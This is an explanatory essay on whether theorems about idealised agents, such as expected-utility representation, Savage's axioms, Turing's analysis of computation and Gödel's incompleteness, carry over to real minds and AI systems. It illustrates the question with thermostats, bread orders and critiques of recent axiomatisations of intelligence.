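# Do theorems about ideal agents apply to real minds and machines?

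## What does a theorem about an ideal agent claim?

An ideal agent is a mathematical model of something that makes choices. The model leaves out most of what limits real choosers, such as fatigue and lack of time, and keeps a few properties that mathematicians can reason about exactly. Economists, logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems about many such agents, including choosers whose preferences never conflict, learners with unlimited computing power, and reasoners who believe only what a consistent formal system can prove. They or their readers have often gone on to draw conclusions about humans or artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those conclusions follow depends on how well the real system matches the ideal one, which a proof about the ideal agent cannot show.

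The problem comes up constantly in agent foundations, a field that seeks mathematical theories of agency, mainly to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) divides the field's work into two branches. Normative work concerns how an agent ought to reason or choose, and in this field it aims to find out how one could in principle build an ideal agent. Descriptive work tries to understand existing agents, with the distant hope of reading goals off the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel. A mismatch between theory and behavior can disprove a descriptive claim but not a normative one. Someone whose preferences run in a circle is a counterexample to the claim that people's preferences are never circular, but not to the claim that they ought not to be.

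### Axioms and what they refer to

An axiom is a statement that a formal theory assumes without proof, and a theorem is a statement derived from the axioms. Every theorem is therefore a conditional: if the axioms hold, the conclusion holds. The proof establishes this conditional, but it is no evidence that the axioms are true of anything in particular.

In his lecture *Geometry and Experience*, Albert Einstein (1921) said that "as far as the propositions of mathematics refer to reality, they are not certain", and that as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality. His example was the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. Older geometers took this for a self-evident truth about lines. On the modern view, "point" and "straight line" mean only what the axioms say they mean. To make a claim about the world, Einstein added the proposition that solid bodies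 can be arranged in just the ways that Euclid's geometry allows. With that addition, geometry becomes a branch of physics, and experience can contradict it.

The added proposition is an interpretation, a rule that specifies which features of a real system a theory's symbols stand for. Changing the interpretation can change whether the axioms are true. If "straight line" stands for the edge of a ruler, Einstein's axiom holds on a tabletop, as far as anyone can check. If it stands for a great circle on the Earth's surface, the axiom is false, because every meridian joins the north pole to the south pole. Euclid's theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is then no longer guaranteed, and it is in fact false. For example, a triangle with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has three right angles. Euclid's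 proof is still valid. *A General Theory of Intelligence* observes that when an application of a formal theory fails, people give up the belief that the theory applies in that way and leave the theory itself unchanged. For the same reason, a valid proof is not evidence for any application.

The target system is the real person, animal or machine to which someone applies a theorem. The term comes from the philosophy of science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses it for the selected part of the world that a model represents. Theories seldom fit their targets exactly. An idealisation is an assumption that its user knows to be false of the target but adopts anyway to make the theory tractable. For example, a theory may assume perfectly rigid bodies, although heat and outside forces alter the shape of every real body. Einstein replied to the objection that no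 real body is perfectly rigid by saying that physicists can determine the state of a measuring rod accurately enough to let it stand in for the ideal one. His reply works for rods because physicists know how far a rod expands with each degree of warming. A comparable correction is often missing for minds and AI systems.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard example of a theorem about ideal choosers in 1944. It has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

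| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | A ≼ B or B ≼ A |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B |
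| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, leaves their order unchanged | For 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≼ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C |

The table depends on two assumptions about the lotteries. The agent must have preferences over every probabilistic mixture of the lotteries, and must treat a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall odds.

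Expected utility is the average of an option's outcome values, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u, the utility function, assigns a number to each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u exists for which A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B). Results of this type go by the name of representation theorems: proofs that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some numerical quantity.

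The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with three holidays where the numbers come from. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Her ranking alone supports very little arithmetic, since the values 0, 1 and 2 fit it and so do 0, 1 and 100. On the first set of values an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff averages out level with Bangkok, and on the second it is fifty times as good. Continuity supplies what is missing. Offer her Bangkok for certain, or else a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and then

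u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

That number determines how she must choose between options she has not yet faced. Suppose the first option is a 60% chance of Bangkok (otherwise Amsterdam) and the second is a 50% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam). Independence allows us to replace Bangkok in the first option with the lottery she finds equally good, a 75% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam). The first option then becomes a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance of Cardiff, so she must prefer the second, which also has the higher expected utility (0.5 against 0.45).

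The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Values of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, and the last comparison then becomes 2.8 against 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing how hot it is. Comparing two people's utility numbers therefore cannot show which of them wants Cardiff more.

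The traveller did no sums in this construction, and u summarises preferences she already had. She could choose by habit, by gut feeling or from a long list drawn up in advance, and u would still exist as long as her preferences fitted the axioms. Theorists disagree about whether utility is anything more than this. Some hold that it corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with mid-century decision theorists and with economists today. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is compatible with both positions, and it does not imply that a machine whose preferences fit the axioms has u stored inside it.

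They also did not prove that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. That requires a separate argument. The usual one for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences poorer.

### Agents that act over time

The agent in this theorem only ranks lotteries. Many results about AI concern agents that act repeatedly, and stating them requires two more terms. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation or history. A Markov decision process models an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

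A heated room can be modelled with three states (cold, comfortable and hot) and two actions, heating and not heating. Transition probabilities describe how the room behaves. For example, a cold room with the heating on might have an 80% chance of being comfortable an hour later. The reward is 1 for each comfortable hour and 0 for any other. With two actions in each of three states, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies that depend only on the present state. A household thermostat carries out one of them, heating when the room is cold and not otherwise. A mathematician can work out the expected total reward of all eight and may well find that this one is optimal, meaning that none of the others does better. The thermostat does no such calculation, and nothing inside it corresponds to the reward, which the modeller wrote in.

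### Four questions to ask of a thermostat

Anyone who carries a theorem over to a real system has four questions to answer.

1. What in the system do the symbols stand for?
2. Are the axioms true of it, on that reading?
3. Must they hold exactly, or is nearly good enough?
4. Does the conclusion, translated back into facts about the system, amount to what its user claims?

A thermostat is a useful test case because how it works is well understood. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) holds that agency comes in degrees, and lists the thermostat, which pursues a temperature, before the chess engine, which plans many moves ahead. Suppose someone goes further and cites von Neumann and Morgenstern to claim that a thermostat maximises expected utility and has the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. This thermostat turns the heating on when the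 room cools to 19°C and off when it warms to 21°C.

To apply the symbols to a thermostat, we first have to say what they mean. Let the outcomes be room temperatures a few minutes from now, and let A ≼ B mean that if heating would lead to one of these two temperatures and not heating would lead to the other, the thermostat does whichever leads to B. This interpretation assumes a contested view, popular among economists, that preferences are just patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. That view can't be used here because a thermostat makes no judgements.

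On that view, completeness is supposed to hold automatically, since an agent that must choose will always choose something. But nobody can offer a thermostat a choice between 20°C for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of 22°C and a 1/4 chance of 15°C. It has a sensor and a switch, and no part of it responds to probabilities. The theorem requires a ranking of all such lotteries, and the thermostat's switching behaviour determines almost none of that ranking.

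The comparisons that it does fix can also be inconsistent. At exactly 20°C the heating stays on if the room has been warming up and stays off if the room has been cooling down, so the same two outcomes, slightly warmer and slightly cooler, get opposite treatment. The user may call this indifference, but then the utility function no longer predicts what happens at 20°C, although the wiring fully determines it. Alternatively, the user can remove the inconsistency by including in each outcome whether the heating was already on. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in people similarly, arguing that if the context of a choice matters to the chooser, a full description of the option should mention it.

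*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities are assigned to whole histories of action. One can assign 1 to every history in which the system follows its own policy and 0 to all others. A working thermostat, a thermostat with a broken spring and a brick then all maximise expected utility. Einstein described the same freedom in geometry and credited the idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Experiments test geometry and physics only in combination, so one can keep Euclidean geometry whatever the results and adjust the physics. Anyone applying such a theorem to learn about a thermostat or an AI system has to fix what counts as an outcome before looking at the behaviour.

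The theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so if even one comparison breaks an axiom, no utility function represents the whole set of preferences. Real sensors drift by a fraction of a degree, so a real thermostat will sometimes switch at the wrong moment, whatever ordering its user has assigned to it. A heating engineer can justify ignoring this from her knowledge of sensors and houses, but the theorem doesn't help her do so. The Markov decision process raises the same issue, because walls store heat and the next temperature therefore depends on the past few hours as well as on the present reading. She can add the temperature of the walls to the state, or measure the error and decide that it is small enough to accept.

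If the user repairs all this, he can conclude that the device's switching can be described as maximising the average of some function that is highest around 20°C. This doesn't establish what he wanted to say, that the thermostat has a goal and will act to achieve it. If the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, then in a cold room the switch closes, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed for as long as the power lasts. A system that aimed at 20°C and could tell what its actions were doing would stop. The description was true of the thermostat in one particular house, and much of the apparent goal came from how it was wired there.

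*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that even if the arguments for the axioms succeeded, expected utility theory alone would reveal little about which goals an advanced AI system was likely to pursue. To predict those goals, researchers typically have to add other kinds of assumptions, such as assumptions about how the system was trained.

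## What can justify an axiom about minds or machines?

Axioms about preference, belief or intelligence are harder to check than assumptions about a thermostat, which an engineer can open and measure. The arguments people give for these axioms support quite different claims.

Mathematicians also have axioms that they cannot prove from anything more basic. Kurt Gödel argued in *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947) that they could accept a new axiom of set theory, the theory of collections, in much the same way as physicists accept a theory. The axiom would not have to be self-evident if it had many consequences that mathematicians could verify. In *Believing the Axioms* (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy calls this kind of support extrinsic and support from the concept of a set intrinsic, and shows that set theorists have relied on both.

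Arguments about minds and machines use a wider range of reasons. The table applies six of them to transitivity, the axiom that rules out circular preferences.

| Reason | Applied to transitivity | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition about rationality | On reflection, circular preferences seem mistaken | A norm, for people who share the intuition |
| Cost of violation | A series of trades can leave an agent with circular preferences poorer | A norm, for agents that may meet such trades and mind the loss |
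| Observation | Subjects in an experiment choose transitively | A description of those subjects in similar conditions |
| Engineering | A chess program gives each move a score and plays the highest | A description of the program, while it runs as designed |
| Training or evolution | Selection removes circles that lead to bad results | An expectation of rough transitivity where circles used to be costly |
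| Fruitfulness | Together with other axioms, transitivity yields utilities that predict further choices | Use of the axiom in a theory, as long as the predictions succeed |

The engineering argument gives the firmest support, but it covers few cases. The chess program cannot rank moves in a circle because it ranks them by numerical score. This holds only within one search, since with more time the program may look further ahead and score the same move differently. A language model that compares moves two at a time has no such guarantee, so a claim that its preferences are transitive needs either a test or an explanation of why training would have made them so. Arguments from training and evolution depend on what the process selected against. A bird could rank three foods in a circle if its ancestors never met those foods together, because the ranking would not have harmed them.

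Of the reasons for accepting an axiom, fruitfulness is the easiest to abuse. Gödel asked for consequences that mathematicians could verify. An axiom about minds may yield an elegant theorem, but it does not meet this standard until someone has checked the theorem's conclusion against minds.

### Savage's axioms as norms and as descriptions

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known axioms for choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent is given the probabilities in the lotteries it chooses among, but Savage's agent has to supply its own. It chooses among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of nature, or way the world might turn out. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his seven axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility, using one set of probabilities for the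 states.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates the idea with a bread distributor who must place tomorrow's order tonight. His profit depends on the weather:

| | Order 700 loaves | Order 800 loaves | Order 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Suppose he cares only about average profit and orders 800 loaves. If he thought the chance of rain was below about 56%, he would expect to do better by ordering 900, and if he thought it was above 60%, he would expect to do better by ordering 700. His order therefore shows that he puts the chance of rain between those two figures. Anyone who accepts Savage's axioms has to treat all uncertainty this way. Pawitan and Lee point out in *On rereading Savage* (2021) that Donald Trump's re-election and heads on a fair coin then have the same kind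 of probability.

Savage meant his axioms mainly as norms. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him a pair of choices on which many people violate the axioms, Savage violated them too, then decided he had made a mistake. His first answers count against the axioms as a description of how he chose, but not as a standard for correcting his choices. In *Psychological Probabilities*, Savage treated utility theory as psychology. As psychology, it must "stand or fall on its experimental test", and he expected it to fail in many contexts because its psychological assumptions were naive.

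The same axioms can be used to prescribe choices or to describe them, but each use needs its own justification. Suppes presented his axioms for choice, in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956), as open to either use. Savage came to want more than axioms even for the normative use, and wrote in the preface to the 1972 edition of his book that he would now supplement the argument from postulates with less formal arguments.

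### Structural axioms

The distributor had just three options, so his order narrowed his probability of rain only to a range. Savage wanted an exact number, and his sixth axiom supplies the comparisons needed to get one. If an agent finds event A less probable than event B, the axiom requires a way to divide the states into parts so small that adding any one of them to A still leaves it less probable than B. Savage defended this by supposing that the agent has a coin it regards as fair for any number of tosses. Suppose A has probability 0.57 and B has 0.58. Seven tosses can come out in 128 ways, each with a probability of about 0.008, so adding any one of them to A raises its probability to at most about 0.578, which is still below 0.58.

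Suppes calls this a structural axiom because it restricts the agent's surroundings and not its reasoning; lacking a coin doesn't make an agent irrational. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980, describes structural axioms as ones that "facilitate mathematical derivations". Suppes gives the example of a patient who must weigh the risk of dying in major surgery against the effects of an untreated disease. He thinks it very unlikely that imagining a series of coin tosses would help the patient decide rationally.

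He also offers a test. An axiom of pure rationality must stay true when we remove some of the problem's elements. Transitivity passes, since removing an option cannot create a cycle of preferences among the rest. The sixth axiom fails, because removing the coin leaves only two states, rain and no rain, which nobody can divide finely enough. Savage's fifth axiom, which requires the agent to prefer some consequence to another, also fails, because the remaining outcomes may all be equally good. The other five pass.

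The proof also requires an agent to rank some acts that it cannot perform. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, discusses Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and suspects that the sixth is rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl and risk the omelette, or take the time and trouble to break it into a separate bowl. The cook must also rank constant acts, which have the same consequence whatever the state of the egg. One of these, which no cook can perform, ruins the omelette even if the egg is fresh.

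Savage's theorem needs such structural axioms. Suppes reports that some patterns of preference satisfy all five rationality axioms but cannot be represented by any probabilities and utilities. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott found conditions that guarantee probabilities for finite problems without structural axioms. However, these conditions do not fix a unique set of probabilities, and checking them involves sequences of comparisons of every length. Ten basic states already give 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs of events to compare, before counting longer sequences.

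The design of an experiment can justify some structural axioms. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, wanted a theory closer to real experiments, so they assumed a finite number of consequences equally spaced in utility. An experimenter can try to make this assumption true by choosing the prizes.

The distinction affects any argument that a rational AI system must have probabilities and utilities. Savage's theorem supports that conclusion only if we assume axioms that a perfectly rational system could violate, for instance by having no preferences about acts that nobody could perform. Suppes himself says that passing his test does not prove that rationality requires an axiom. Completeness, for example, passes because removing options cannot make the remaining ones incomparable, but it is disputed whether a rational agent must rank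 every pair.

### Small worlds

Savage also limited where his theory applies. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term through two proverbs that Savage quoted, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, an agent can always look before it leaps, because it can foresee every relevant possibility and decide in advance what it would do. The agent must put off some of these decisions in a large world until the situations arise.

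The axioms concern preferences among all acts, meaning all ways of assigning consequences to states. A world becomes large quickly because the number of acts grows exponentially with the number of states. With three consequences, ten states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acts to rank, and thirty states give about 206 trillion. Savage thought that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess in this way was beyond human power.

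He gave no rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent has considered the right states. If the bread distributor never thinks of a strike at the bakery, his preferences can satisfy all seven axioms and still leave him without bread. Binmore objects that modern Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, treat the theory as the rational way to choose in every circumstance. Faster computers let us treat more problems as small worlds. In 2007, for example, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer used computers to show that perfect play in draughts ends in a draw. But draughts has fixed rules and a complete list of positions, and nobody has a complete list of what could happen in running a bakery.

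### Turing's analysis of computation

The strongest example of a justified formalisation is Alan Turing's definition of computation in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). Mathematicians wanted to know whether there were problems that no mechanical procedure could solve, and to prove that there were, they needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. Turing started from a human computer, a clerk who calculates on paper by following rules, and argued for his definition from the clerk's limits.

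The clerk writes symbols in squares, which we can assume lie in a single row. The number of symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing allowed only finitely many states of mind, for the same reason that he limited the symbols. Each elementary step changes one symbol or moves the clerk's attention a limited distance, and the clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view determine what happens next. A finite table can list all these cases. A Turing machine is a simple machine that follows the table, and it gets the same results as the clerk.

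The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute everything a clerk could compute by following rules. Turing argued for it from premises about clerks that readers can assess for themselves. He idealised the clerk by assuming unlimited paper and time and no lapses of attention. This makes the ideal clerk more powerful than any real one, so if the ideal clerk cannot solve a problem by following rules, no real clerk can either.

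Alonzo Church had proposed another definition of computability, based on a notation for functions, and Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, had given one based on systems of equations. Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that these two definitions and Turing's pick out the same functions. But definitions could agree because they share a mistake, and Gödel did not accept Church's proposal until he had seen Turing's analysis.

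Georg Kreisel supplied a further kind of support, the squeezing argument, in *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967). He applied it to logical validity, and Peter Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (2007) applies it to computation. A clerk can carry out anything that a Turing machine does, which gives a lower bound on what clerks can compute. For an upper bound, Smith uses machines that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky designed to be as general as possible while still working in small local steps. These machines operate on a network of cells, which they can rewire. Such a machine can compute whatever a clerk can, but mathematicians have proved that it computes only what Turing machines compute. The two bounds are therefore equal, so the informal concept of what a clerk can compute must coincide with both. A sceptic can still doubt that these machines can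 compute everything a clerk can.

"Intelligence" and "agent" have much weaker support. Everybody agrees that long division is a computation, but people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence. He sorts them by what a machine must share with people to count as intelligent: brain structure, behaviour, problem-solving ability, particular mental functions or general principles. He thinks these different kinds of definition lead to different machines and different fields of research.

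A squeezing argument does not work here because the available sufficient and necessary conditions for thinking are far apart. Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if it passes for a person in conversation, but Wang notes that Turing did not consider this necessary. Responding to one's surroundings is presumably necessary, but a thermostat does that. Definitions come closest to agreeing about ideal choosers. Suppes notes that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, Bernard Koopman and Savage all reached essentially the same formal results. He adds that his criticisms of Savage's axioms also apply to the other theories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

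### Explication and Wang's definition of intelligence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a more modest aim, explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves a purpose better. His example was "fish", which once covered everything that lives in the water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could state more general truths with it. Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

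Wang, an AI researcher, applies these criteria to intelligence. To be similar enough to ordinary usage, a definition must count a normal human as intelligent without depending on features that only humans have, and it must exclude conventional programs for sorting or arithmetic. To be exact, it must not rely on terms such as "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer than "intelligence". A fruitful definition guides the people who build AI systems, and a simple one is easier to use.

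He himself proposes that intelligence is an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks with time limits can arrive at any moment, and that nothing restricts what those tasks or new information may be about. Adapting means using past experience to prepare for the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

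Under these conditions, no solution is guaranteed to be correct or optimal, because the future may differ from the past and the system has no time to consider every possibility. A program that checks every possibility and picks the best is not intelligent by this definition, no matter how good its answers are. Wang accepts that in a stable environment a fixed program may do better than an intelligent system.

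Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that the definition should not include resource limits, because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. Both sides appeal to ordinary usage, so the criterion of similarity does not settle which definition to choose. Wang also concedes that researchers weigh the four criteria subjectively.

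An explication cannot settle factual questions either. Wang observes that if intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well become more intelligent than people. If it means following certain principles, he thinks "superintelligence" could not exist, because a machine that followed those principles would remain comprehensible however powerful it became. The choice between these definitions changes which machines we call superintelligent, but not what they can do or whether anyone can control them.

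### Two axiomatisations from January 2026

In *The science of intelligence*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang asks theorists to introduce and justify their assumptions openly. Two recent papers state their axioms openly but defend them less well.

Kwon and Paeng (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to General Intelligence*, describe the inside of an intelligent system. Their framework, SANC(E₃), concerns how a system forms its own units of representation, which they call tokens. For example, it might hear "with Mom" and "with Dad" and separate the shared part from the parts that differ. Ten axioms govern the process. The system can keep only a limited amount active at once, similar candidates compete, and those that repeatedly lose fade away. Overall the system tends to minimise

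E₃ = λ₁L_rec + λ₂C_struct + λ₃C_update,

a weighted sum of its error in reconstructing events, the complexity of its stock of tokens and the cost of changing that stock.

They derive twelve propositions from these axioms, proving three and sketching proofs of the rest. One proposition is that any such system must forget, which they attribute to finite capacity. But their capacity axiom limits only what is active at one time, so a system with a small working memory could still keep a permanent archive. Forgetting follows from a different axiom, which states that unselected candidates fade. Another proposition is that minimising E₃ strikes a balance between too many tokens and too few. Its proof sketch only cites the axiom that asserts this trade-off.

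Kwon and Paeng defend the axioms as necessary conditions that human intelligence "appears to satisfy", but they report no experiments on people. Even if people satisfy all ten, intelligence may not require them, just as flight does not require feathers even though birds have them. The paper's claim that scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence depends on the axioms being necessary. Kwon and Paeng acknowledge that whether their account is correct is an empirical question, and they are building a prototype. If it succeeds, it will show that a system of this kind can be intelligent, without ruling out other kinds.

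None of these axioms requires success at any outside task. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, does the reverse: he sets conditions on performance and leaves the internal workings open. In his definition an agent A has artificial general intelligence (AGI) only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over them, a score Π and a resource budget B. The first of nine axioms requires that, for a task τ drawn from μ,

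P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the agent must have at least a 95% chance of scoring 0.8 or more on a task drawn in this way. The remaining axioms cover topics such as learning, transfer between tasks and tool use.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution over tasks and not under another. This follows from the definition, since all the probability can go on a task the agent does well or on one it does badly. He concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution. But he grants that a worst-case definition, which demands a good score on every task, is formally well defined. He rejects it because one badly chosen task would make it useless. That is an argument from fruitfulness, and it does not show that no absolute definition exists. On a finite list of tasks, an agent that does well on each task does well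 under every distribution.

Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status, but his proof covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent never fails on the original tasks. Replacing 6% of them with tasks it fails disqualifies it under the first axiom, but replacing 1% does not. Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can correctly certify AGI for every agent. Rice proved that no program can decide, from the code of any given program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Rice's proof concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's agents must keep within a budget. If there were a thousand tasks, each with a time limit, a certifier could run the agent on all of them.

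Majumdar defends his approach by arguing that one-sentence definitions fail. "Human-level intelligence", for example, has no fixed meaning because people vary and no standard list of tasks exists. In an appendix he alters several axioms and reports that his conclusions still hold, but every variant keeps the task distribution, which is what makes AGI relative. He does not check the axioms against clear cases. Under one axiom, an agent counts as AGI only if access to tools raises its average score by a fixed amount. An agent that already scored perfectly on every task without tools would therefore not count, which is a serious fault by Carnap's criterion of similarity.

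## Do the limits proved by Gödel and Turing bind machines but not minds?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about numbers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later used this result to argue that human minds are not machines. Several computer scientists have used related theorems about programs to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is safe. The theorems are not in dispute, so both arguments depend on whether minds and machines meet the theorems' conditions.

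### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every formal system F that meets three conditions:

1. F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
2. F is effectively axiomatised, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom.
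3. F can express a modest amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication.

Every such system has a sentence in its own language that it neither proves nor disproves.

A system that fails any one of the three conditions can be complete, meaning that it settles every question its language can express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven simple axioms supply enough arithmetic, but a standard theory of addition alone is complete, as is Alfred Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves every sentence. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is both consistent and complete, but no mechanical procedure can pick out its members.

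Gödel constructed a specific undecided sentence. He first gave every formula a number. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and = has code 2, for example, "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get numbers too, and a calculation can check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another. Gödel used this to write a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G in F.

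Suppose F proved G. Some number would encode that proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then prove the negation of G too, so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. To show that F does not disprove G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence to show that consistency is enough.

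"Unprovable" here means unprovable in F. If we add G to F as an axiom, the new system proves G in one line, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F with slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It can still prove that if F is consistent, then G is true.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

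1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine, there is something a mind can do that the machine cannot.
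5. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Turing had already objected that beating one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine could answer the question it failed. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine it is. Adding the Gödel sentence that a machine cannot prove produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever follows a finite rule, and a mind can use that rule to construct one more.

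AI systems proved new mathematical theorems in 2026, so machines can do original mathematics. This does not refute Lucas, who accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. His argument required only one sentence that a mind could recognise as true and the machine could not.

### Can anyone see that the Gödel sentence is true?

Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional as well as Lucas can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* credits the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam with the objection that a person must know F is consistent to assert G outright. If F accurately models that person, the second theorem implies they cannot prove its consistency.

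Suppose someone proposes that Lucas's arithmetic consists of the usual axioms plus Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, this system is consistent. If it is false, the usual axioms can prove that some even number is a counterexample, so the system is inconsistent. Lucas could therefore know that the system's Gödel sentence was true only if he knew that the conjecture was true. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture since 1742 without settling it, and Gödel's method does not help them do so.

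Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also pointed out that the second theorem rules out only a proof of a system's consistency inside that system. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, used methods that go beyond elementary arithmetic to prove that it is consistent. Finally, Lucas thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

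None of this shows that people are consistent. A contradiction can stay hidden for a long time, and Lucas mentions that naive set theory, which grew out of common sense, turned out to contain one. Gentzen's proof is only as trustworthy as the methods it uses, as Lucas concedes. An assumption may also be false even if we cannot do without it.

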